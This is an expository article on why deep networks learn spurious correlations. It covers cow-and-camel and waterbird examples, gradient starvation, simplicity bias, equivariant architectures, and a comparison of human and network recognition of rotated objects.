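# Why Deep Networks Learn Spurious Correlations, and Whether Built-in Symmetry and Structure Can Prevent It

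## Spurious features, shifted data and symmetry

Training a deep network adjusts its many parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples, regardless of why each example has its label. Networks therefore often learn to predict from properties that accompany the label in the training data without determining it, and their accuracy drops on data where those properties no longer accompany the label. Researchers call this relying on spurious correlations, or shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation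 for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still describes such reliance as quite common across benchmarks. The features involved include image backgrounds, textures, rare words and clinical rules of thumb.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand in green pasture, and most camels stand in desert. The network minimises its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it misclassifies a cow on a beach.

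Suppose a training set has 1,000 cows, 95% of them on grass, and 1,000 camels, 95% of them on sand. We can compare a rule that uses only the color of the ground (green means cow) with one that uses only the animal's shape.

| Photographs | Number in training | Background rule, correct | Shape rule, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 100% | 100% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 0% | 100% |
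| Camels on sand | 950 | 100% | 100% |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| All training photographs | 2,000 | 95% | 100% |
| New photographs with the association reversed | – | 5% | 100% |

In this example, the animal's shape is the core feature, a property of the input that determines the label and continues to do so when the data change. The ground is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. "Shortcut" means nearly the same, though Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that "spurious" often refers to accidents of a poorly constructed dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model learns easily. Either term can describe a real correlation, such as cows mostly standing on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it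 did in the past.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, and a loss ℓ that measures how far a prediction lies from the label, it chooses the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training examples:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every photograph counts equally in that average. The 50 photographs of cows on sand make up 2.5% of the total, so a network can get all of them wrong without changing the average much.

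The usual test does not expose the problem either. Developers set aside a random part of the data, which has the same 95% association as the rest, so the background rule scores about 95% there too. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, so measuring it requires a test set that is not a random sample of the same data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) introduced one for animal photographs, using images from twenty camera traps. Each camera stays in one place and its background hardly changes, so testing at new locations separates the animals from the backgrounds they appeared with in training.

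Training data can be divided into environments, each collected under one set of conditions, and the spurious association has a fixed strength within each. For example, cows might stand in pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Arjovsky and colleagues define the OOD risk of a predictor f as its worst case, max over e of Rₑ(f), where Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e. The maximum covers every environment that could arise, including those nobody has sampled.

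Worst-group accuracy needs only one test set. It is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature, using the same combinations as the table. ("Group" has its everyday sense here; in the mathematics of symmetry it means a set of transformations.) The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Real networks show a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, placing 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. They trained a standard image classifier on 4,795 of these pictures by empirical risk minimisation until it labelled every one correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average, with each combination weighted by its share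 of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst combination. On photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and very few blond men, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

### What the training data leave open

Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the extreme case that *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls a perfect spurious correlation. The shape rule and the background rule then both have zero training error, and even a million more photographs of the same kind would not change that.

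Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and suppose the learner receives two numbers, a for the animal's shape and b for the background, both equal to y throughout training. The linear predictor u·a + v·b fits all the training data exactly whenever u + v = 1, an equation with infinitely many solutions. The solution u = 1, v = 0 uses only the shape, the solution u = 0, v = 1 uses only the background, and the rest mix the two. For a cow on sand, a = +1 and b = −1, so the prediction is u − v, which is +1 for the shape-only solution and −1 for the background-only solution.

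D'Amour, Heller and colleagues make the same comparison with underdetermined equations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They repeatedly trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The networks performed similarly on ordinary test data but differently on stress tests, which are designed to probe one particular behaviour.

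In a toy task from Geirhos and colleagues, at least three rules fit the training pictures, which showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort them by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, learned the location rule and did no better than chance on test pictures where location was no longer tied to shape.

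When the association is 95% instead of 100%, the training set includes 100 photographs that the background rule gets wrong. They are weaker evidence against the rule than they seem, because a classifier can also reach zero training error by relying on the background and memorising the 100 exceptions. The bird classifier scored perfectly on the training exceptions but only 60.0% on the worst combination at test time, so it behaved more like that than like a classifier that had learned a rule about birds.

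In some tasks, predictors that use the spurious feature fit the training distribution better than those that don't. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the image lacks, in which case the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the marks. But the marks are missing when the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis. A better way of choosing among predictors that fit equally well cannot solve this problem, because predictors that ignore the marks fit worse.

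Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another that fits the training data equally well. In *Geometric Deep Learning*, Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) describe it as choosing, among all functions g with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ on every training example, the one with the smallest C(g), where C is some measure of complexity. Even a network that can approximate almost any function has such a bias. Developers may impose the measure explicitly, as a penalty on large parameters, or it may come from the optimisation procedure without anyone choosing it.

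The cow example has a hidden bias of this kind. Gradient descent on an underdetermined least-squares problem, started from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. When a and b are the same size, that solution is u = v = ½, and a cow on sand scores 0. If the background signal is twice as large (b = 2y), gradient descent ends at u = 0.2, v = 0.4, and the cow on sand scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it is classified as a camel. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), a collection of small test problems, makes the background signal in its cow-and-camel task a hundred times the size of the animal signal.

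Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. The result is often a simplicity bias, which means that trained networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label.

### Turning a photograph

A mild preference, such as one for smooth functions, helps little with images. Bronstein and colleagues point out that if we know only that a function changes gradually, the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and a photograph has at least one dimension per pixel. They look to symmetry for a stronger preference.

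Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, by design, could not have used the location shortcut in the stars and moons example. It applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so moving a star changes where the filters respond but not the responses themselves. The shortcuts a symmetry removes depend on the transformations it covers, so such a network could still have counted white pixels, whose number does not change when a star moves.

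A group is a set of transformations where composing any two, or undoing any one, gives a transformation in the set. The rotations of a square photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, rotating by 90 and then 270 degrees is the same as rotating by 0, so each of those two rotations undoes the other. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended convolution from shifts to larger groups, including p4, which combines shifts with these rotations. The orbit of an input x under a group G is the set {gx : g in G} of all the versions of x that the group produces. Under the four rotations, a photograph of a cow has an orbit of four images, while a centred plus sign has an orbit of one because every rotation leaves it unchanged.

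A function f is invariant if applying a transformation g to its input leaves the output unchanged: f(gx) = f(x). A classifier that labels cows should be invariant to rotation, because a cow in a tilted photograph is still a cow. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms the output in the same way: f(gx) = g f(x). A function that traces the cow's outline should be equivariant, because the outline should turn with the picture.

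An image with pixels p and q in the top row and r and s in the bottom row illustrates the difference between invariance and equivariance. A quarter turn clockwise puts r and p on top and s and q below. The sum p + q + r + s does not change, so it is invariant. Squaring every pixel is equivariant, because turning and then squaring gives the same image as squaring and then turning. The sum of the top row minus the sum of the bottom row is neither. It changes from (p + q) − (r + s) to (r + p) − (s + q), and the new value can't be computed from the old one alone.

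Cohen and Welling define equivariance broadly enough that the output may transform differently from the input. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not transform at all. They prefer equivariance for the inner layers because invariant features lose the arrangement of the parts. A layer that detected two eyes and a mouth, each in any orientation, could not distinguish a face from a jumble of those parts. Ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations.

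An unconstrained model is a network whose architecture does not enforce a given symmetry. It can still learn the symmetry through data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. The learned symmetry may be only approximate, whereas a built-in symmetry holds exactly for all parameter values.

The designer has to choose the symmetry group, and the choice can be wrong. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. Even when a transformation preserves the label, the original and transformed inputs may not be equally likely in the data (distributional symmetry breaking). Few photographs show a cow upside down, for instance. A rotated photograph of a cow on grass also still shows grass, so a perfectly rotation-invariant classifier can still use the grass to identify cows. To prevent this, a transformation would have to change the background while keeping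 the animal, which no fixed rearrangement of pixels can do.

### Separate parts for separate factors

Swapping the ground would be easy if a network represented the animal and the ground separately. A network's representation of a picture is the list of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The representation is disentangled if each independent factor of variation has its own separate part. For a picture of one object that varies in shape, colour and position, sliding the object to the left would then change only the position part. An entangled representation can hold the same information. If one number is colour plus position and another is colour minus position, simple arithmetic recovers both factors, but sliding the object changes both numbers. Cohen and Welling connect disentangling to symmetry in one sentence, describing it as breaking the transformations that act on an equivariant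 representation into smaller pieces.

Separate parts are attractive because a few pictures can cover every factor value. Three shapes, four colours and nine positions make 108 different pictures but only 16 factor values, and nine well-chosen pictures can show all 16. Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on the remaining 99, or more generally on new combinations of factors that each occurred in training. When every training cow stands on grass, a cow on sand is such a combination. However, separation alone does not settle the label. Even if a classifier has one part for the animal and another for the ground, training on those photographs still gives only the equation u + v = 1.

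Researchers disagree about what is missing and what to do about it. Some would give networks the kind of structure that people bring to a task, some would build symmetry or other algebraic constraints into the architecture, some rely on scale and varied data, and some would change the training signal. These views differ on whether built-in symmetry helps on shifted data, whether networks that represent factors separately generalise to new combinations of them, and whether the benefit of built-in symmetry lasts as models grow.

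## Why gradient training favours spurious features

At each step, gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, making the largest changes to the weights that lower it fastest. A feature that is large in the input, present in many examples or easy to compute therefore gains weight early, whether or not it determines the label. The examples it fits then contribute little to later steps, which leaves little gradient for learning slower features. Researchers broadly agree on this outline but disagree about which part of the training procedure is responsible and whether longer training corrects the problem.

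### Two features, two weights

In a simple example, a model predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from two inputs. The core feature x_c always equals y, and the spurious feature x_s equals 3y in 95% of cases and −3y in the other 5%. The model computes the score w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s and predicts its sign. The margin m is y times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss on one case is log(1 + e^(−m)), and each case contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 when m is zero, nearly 0 when m is large and positive, and nearly 1 when the model gets the case badly wrong.

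Both weights start at zero, so each case's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 0.5. The gradient on the core weight (taken in the direction that lowers the loss) is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the spurious weight it is 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35. The spurious feature is wrong in one case out of twenty, but it is three times as large, so its weight moves almost three times as fast. The table shows how the model changes during training with a step size of 1.

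| Steps taken | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin, majority | Margin, exceptions | Next gradient on core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 | 0.07 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

After one step, the model fits the majority and gets every exception wrong. The gradient on the core weight has fallen to about 0.06, whereas it would be 0.38 at this point without the spurious feature. About five sixths of the remaining gradient comes from the exceptions, which also bring the spurious weight back down. By about the 23rd step, the model classifies every example correctly.

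Without the exceptions, x_s = 3y in every training case. The two gradients then keep the ratio 1 to 3 throughout training, and the weights grow in the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest pair of weights that gives every training case a margin of at least 1. That solution is (0.1, 0.3). A new case with its spurious feature flipped has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model misclassifies it. Further training only makes both weights larger, because the spurious feature matches the label in every training case.

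### Simplicity bias

The two features above differ only in size, but features of photographs also differ in how complicated a rule a classifier needs to use them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this by counting the straight pieces in the simplest decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from a feature. If the positive examples lie to the right of zero and the negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five slabs along an axis, the boundary needs four.

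"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proved a result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The data had d − 2 coordinates of noise and two features that could each predict the label alone. One feature was linear, and the other was a three-slab feature, on which one class lies between two groups of the other. After a constant number of training steps, the network classified new data almost perfectly, but its weights on the slab feature had hardly moved from their starting values. Its weights on the linear feature were larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d. The network relied on the linear feature even when the slab feature separated the classes by a much larger margin.

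The experiments tested whether networks relied on a feature by shuffling its values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. Accuracy did not change when all the complex features were shuffled at once, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. In an image version, each picture showed a handwritten zero or one above a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without a digit to use.

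The bias towards simple features persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues trained small networks on data with one linear feature that was right at most 95% of the time and many seven-slab features that were each always right. The networks scored about 95% on new data, but about 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. The same networks reached 100% when trained on the slab features alone.

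These datasets are artificial, and applying the results to real photographs depends on Shah and colleagues' stated hypothesis that real spurious features are simple. They also note that, although their search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings was unsuccessful, some other variant of gradient descent might work. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define simplicity bias without a list of features, which makes the idea easier to apply to real images. They call a network simplicity-biased if its output depends essentially on a low-dimensional projection of the input, and they found such dependence in networks trained on photographs, including the birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. A low-dimensional projection could still contain a core feature, so this definition does not by itself identify a shortcut.

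### Gradient starvation

A preference for simple features explains which feature a network learns first, but not why it fails to add the second one later, when using both would give a safer classifier. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one reason this happens. The most frequent features in a class reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones, so the network learns the rarer ones more slowly.

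Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined this formally in *Gradient Starvation*. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ the trained model's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if dzⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0, meaning that strengthening feature i weakens the trained model's response to feature j. This happens in the two-weight model when the correlation is perfect. If the spurious feature has size s, the maximum-margin solution gives the core feature a weight of 1/(1 + s²), which falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as s goes from 1 to 3.

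"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves that the stronger of two features reduces how much a network learns from the weaker one when it is trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The proof assumes that there are two classes, in which case cross-entropy is the logistic loss, that the network is so wide that its output is effectively linear in its parameters, and that the two features overlap slightly in the examples they help to fit.

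In an accompanying experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to classify points in a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a vertical line just fitted between the classes, it used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or the Adam optimiser.

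Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the point with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks each best move. A network can fit the book by learning the arrows, and after that, training no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though every page contains the information it would need. They consider the failure to be that the network doesn't learn chess, rather than that it learns the arrows. They also note that starvation is useful when the arrows are also present at test time, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker and possibly accidental patterns.

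### Skews, and what extra parameters do

In both the chess book and the shifted points, the strong feature fits every training example. Most real datasets contain exceptions, and in the two-weight model 5% of exceptions were enough for the model to learn the core feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur asked why ordinary training still fails on data with exceptions, even in easy tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They named two causes, statistical skew and geometric skew.

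The statistical skew is an effect of finite training time. In the two-weight model, the spurious weight stops falling when the gradient from the majority examples balances the gradient from the exceptions. For large margins, this happens when 0.95·e^(−w_c − 3w_s) = 0.05·e^(−w_c + 3w_s), which gives w_s = ln(19)/6 ≈ 0.49. The core weight grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The ratio of spurious to core weight therefore goes to zero, but halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps. At any realistic stopping point, the model will still misclassify an exception whose core feature is faint, such as a half-hidden cow on sand.

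The geometric skew affects the solution that training approaches, so training for longer does not remove it. Fitting many examples takes larger weights than fitting a few. A learner biased towards small weights can therefore keep them smaller by using the spurious feature to classify most examples and fitting only the exceptions by other means.

We can see this by letting the two-weight model memorise. Suppose there are 100 cases, five of them exceptions, and each case also has a private input of size 10 that is zero for all the others. This is a crude stand-in for the incidental detail by which a large network can recognise one particular photograph. The maximum-margin solution now has a core weight of 0.21, a spurious weight of 0.21, and a weight of size 0.14 on each exception's private input. It fits all 100 cases. A new exception has no memorised input, so its margin is 0.21 − 0.64, or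 about −0.42, and the model gets it wrong. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, memorising 500 exceptions would add too much to the weight norm, and the solution has a core weight of 0.95 and a spurious weight of 0.015. The number of exceptions therefore matters as well as their share. But in this toy model, the norm needed to use the core feature doesn't depend on the number of cases. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that fitting the majority without the shortcut requires a larger norm as examples accumulate, so using the shortcut can still reduce the norm in large datasets.

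Overparameterisation, meaning more parameters than the training data require, supplies the private inputs. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed that overparameterisation can increase reliance on spurious features even when the training loss gives extra weight to the minority. The toy model shows how this can happen, because its solution depends only on the requirement that every case have a margin of at least 1, and multiplying a case's loss by ten does not change that requirement.

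That result did not show what extra parameters do under ordinary, unweighted training. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, answered this question for regression, where the label is a number and the loss is the squared error. They replace the core part of an input with one from an unrelated example and measure the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any covariance that remains must come from the spurious part.

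For linear regression with more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, this covariance averages to zero over the label noise. It becomes positive when training includes a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, because spreading a prediction over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than relying on one. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under some conditions on the data, the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty on a random held-out sample will therefore get a model that relies partly on the spurious feature, since that feature improves predictions on the sample.

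A random-features model is a network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. When it has many more parameters than examples, its predictions match those of linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if the developer applies no penalty. The size of this implicit penalty depends on how nonlinear the activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) is. With 400-dimensional features and 2,000 examples, the tanh function acts like a penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relies on the spurious feature. An almost linear function acts like a penalty of about 0.005, and the model barely relies on it. Because the first layer is never trained, this result cannot describe how a network learns features. However, a fully trained two-layer network showed the same pattern on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks.

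### Availability against predictivity

Simplicity and strength both combine how well a feature predicts the label with how easy it is to use. Hermann and colleagues separated these into predictivity, which is how often a feature indicates the right label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They varied availability by enlarging a feature or by passing it through layers of a random network that the model would have to undo.

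One study generated data from one core feature and one shortcut feature, then compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier, because even that classifier uses a shortcut to some extent when the shortcut carries information. The core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. With enough extra availability, they preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. This excess reliance on the shortcut grew with the depth of the network and was larger with ReLU or tanh units than with linear ones.

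In images, a feature's availability depends on properties such as its size and colour. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a standard image classifier favoured whichever shape covered more pixels. On the bird photographs, shrinking the background relative to the bird, blanking out patches of the background, and removing its colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat. The bird results are better evidence about photographs than the slab experiments, because the interventions change real backgrounds without changing their correlation with the label.

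Their theoretical result is weaker than it looks. Using an approximation for very wide two-layer networks, they prove that a linear network has no availability bias and that a ReLU network always favours the more available of two equally predictive features. Their test measures how the prediction function changes shape when a feature is rescaled. In the linear case, the approximation allows only one shape, so the measure is zero by construction. In the ReLU case, the measure is equally sensitive to both features up to the eighth derivative, and a difference first appears in the ninth. This establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

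The two-weight model prefers the larger feature even though it is linear, at least when the correlation is perfect. A linear model is unbiased by feature size only when the data determine a single best solution. When the classes overlap, as they did in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the logistic loss has one best solution, and tripling the size of a feature divides its best weight by three. When many solutions fit the data perfectly, the loss does not force this correction, and training favours the larger feature.

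### A proof for XOR

Most of these proofs hold the network's internal features fixed or treat the whole network as linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the training of a two-layer ReLU network without either simplification. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, so it is +1 exactly when they differ. Neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value, x₃, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining values are noise. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimating the gradient at each step from a small, fresh batch of examples.

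In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on x₃, the spurious feature, takes the same sign as its output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The core weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but their contribution starts out smaller by a factor of √d, or about 100 with 10,000 inputs. By the end of this second phase, the network's prediction is simply the sign of x₃.

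The third phase takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins and contribute little gradient, so the spurious weight grows more slowly. The core weights receive even less gradient, because their gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions. This happens with about as much data as the same network would need to learn XOR if x₃ carried no information.

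The theorem assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d. If the share stays constant, the growing spurious weight eventually overshoots, the exceptions pull it back, and the pressure on the core feature eases. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share of exceptions, several hidden units learned the core feature at around step 500, while other units still carried the spurious feature.

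For this case they offer only an idealised calculation with a single hidden unit. Once the spurious weight has settled, the core weight overtakes it after a time

τ = log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where w₀ is the core weight at that moment and τ counts steps multiplied by the learning rate. If w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives about 18 for 5% of exceptions, 59 for 1% and 400 for 0.1%. These are not forecasts for a real network, but they show how steeply the wait grows as exceptions become rare.

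Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had found much of this by experiment. Each of their features was a parity, the product of several ±1 inputs, which is harder to learn with more inputs. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused some delay. Yet even at 99% correlation the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. They calculate that once the network has made the best use of the spurious feature, the gradient towards the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation, where λ is the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. This factor is 0.19 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.04 when 1% are.

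The results also show that networks do not always learn core and spurious features in separate phases. Staircase functions build up from easy terms to hard ones, and they give training curves more like those of real data. On these functions, the network learned both features at the same time, so methods that look for exceptions to the spurious correlation among an early model's mistakes failed. In both kinds of task, the network represented the core feature in its own set of units, which is why retraining only the last layer can work.

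### Architecture, optimiser or loss

Hermann and colleagues attribute the bias to the architecture, as a basic property of deep nonlinear networks. Bombari and Mondelli's hidden penalty supports this view because it depends on the activation function. But the two-weight model has no hidden layer and still shows the bias, with its weights ending at (0.1, 0.3). So nonlinearity and depth can strengthen the bias without being its only source.

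Pezeshki and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, as do Puli, Zhang and colleagues in the title of *Don't Blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning Due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). The best evidence comes from experiments that change the loss but keep the network. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which in their theory stops features from competing. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. The experiment used test data to choose its settings, so 68.4% is a best-case result. The network still used colour, but it had also learned the digit shapes, which now had more influence on its predictions. On the photographs of celebrities,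 a version of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy in predicting hair colour from about 40% to 83%.

So the loss affects the bias, but the bias doesn't depend on using cross-entropy. Shah and colleagues proved their theorem for the hinge loss, which is zero for any example whose margin is large enough. Bombari and Mondelli used squared error. In the earlier least-squares example, where the background signal was twice the size of the animal signal, gradient descent also produced a model that classified a cow on sand as a camel.

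The optimiser matters because it selects among solutions that fit equally well. Adam rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so in the perfectly correlated two-weight model it would move both weights by nearly equal amounts. At weights (0.25, 0.25), an ordinary case has a margin of 1 and a flipped case has a margin of −0.5. The flipped case is still misclassified, though by less than with a margin of −0.8. This is consistent with Pezeshki and colleagues' finding that Adam did not restore the curved boundary. Together, the results suggest that no single component causes the bias. It appears whenever one feature lowers the loss sooner and the training data then provide too little evidence to correct the model's reliance on it. Each component changes how much evidence is needed.

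The same condition explains the disagreement about whether longer training helps. Gradient starvation, the geometric skew and the wide-network analysis of availability all describe the solution that training ends at, so they imply no benefit from continuing. In the statistical skew, Qiu and colleagues' experiments and LaBonte and Muthukumar's constant-share case, the network learns the core feature late, so more steps should help, though it may need very many more.

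The optimistic results on parities and XOR come from training on fresh examples at every step. Because the exceptions are always new, the network cannot memorise them, and their gradients keep moving it towards the core feature. On a fixed dataset, the network can fit its exceptions individually. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on the 95% feature reached 98.4% to 99.9% training accuracy while still relying only on that feature for new data, so they had evidently memorised most of the examples that feature misclassified. A memorised exception has a comfortable margin and contributes no more to the gradient than any other fitted example. A classifier that has memorised its 56 waterbirds on land therefore learns almost nothing more from them with further training.

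## The case that people learn structure and networks learn correlations

Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers attribute networks' problems to what the networks learn rather than how long they train. They think people infer the parts, relations, causes and rules behind what they see, often from a few examples, while a network fits whatever associations lower its loss.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) gave a well-known statement of this view in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Someone who sees a single example of an unfamiliar handwritten character can usually recognise another one, copy it and break it into strokes. Lake and colleagues attribute this to people representing the character both as an arrangement of strokes and as the result of a hand drawing them. "Structure" here means parts plus a causal account of how they came to be there. Their proposal allows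 researchers to keep neural networks and add these ingredients to them.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. By this definition, a network that needs a million examples may be less intelligent than a person who does slightly worse after three. For Chollet, structure is a rule a learner can work out from a few demonstrations and apply to a new case.

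Researchers who test the view that people learn structure and networks learn correlations also use "structure" for other things, such as the arrangement of an object's parts in space, the parallel sides of a geometric figure, or the way a network divides up a computation. A learner could have one of these without the others.

### Objects in unusual poses

An upside-down chair has the same parts, in the same relation to each other, as an upright one. A learner that represents those relations should recognise both. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 147 images of 3D models, 51 upright and 96 rotated. The models covered 51 kinds of object and had no background, so context could not help. Twenty-four people chose between two labels for each image, first after a brief glimpse and then with unlimited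 time. The glimpse lasted 40 milliseconds for half of them and 150 milliseconds for the other half, and a flickering pattern followed it.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
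| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored between 91% and 100% on the same objects tilted by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the images did not cause their errors.

The choice of images exaggerates the gap between people and networks. Ollikka and colleagues picked 45 of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, and they used its mistake as the wrong label. The five classifiers scored 54.2% on those images and 80.0% on the other 51. People scored close to 100% on both sets, so a gap remains when those 45 images are excluded.

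Viewing time complicates the comparison, because after 40 milliseconds people did about as badly on rotated objects as the classifiers did. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people need the extra time to gather more evidence, pass signals back and forth between brain areas, or move their eyes across the object. The classifiers process every image in the same fixed number of steps. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from working longer on hard images rather than from having learned a better description of objects.

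People made different mistakes from the networks even when they had only 40 milliseconds to see each image. Error consistency measures how far two viewers' rate of being both right or both wrong exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time will agree in this way on 58% of images by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so if they agreed on 79%, their error consistency would be (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of the people who had 40 milliseconds. For example, all the classifiers mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, possibly because its legs resemble matchsticks, while most people got it right. People had more trouble with a jellyfish shaped like a lampshade, which the networks could identify from the pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude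 that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. This is still a hypothesis, since they did not vary the objects' texture separately from their shape.

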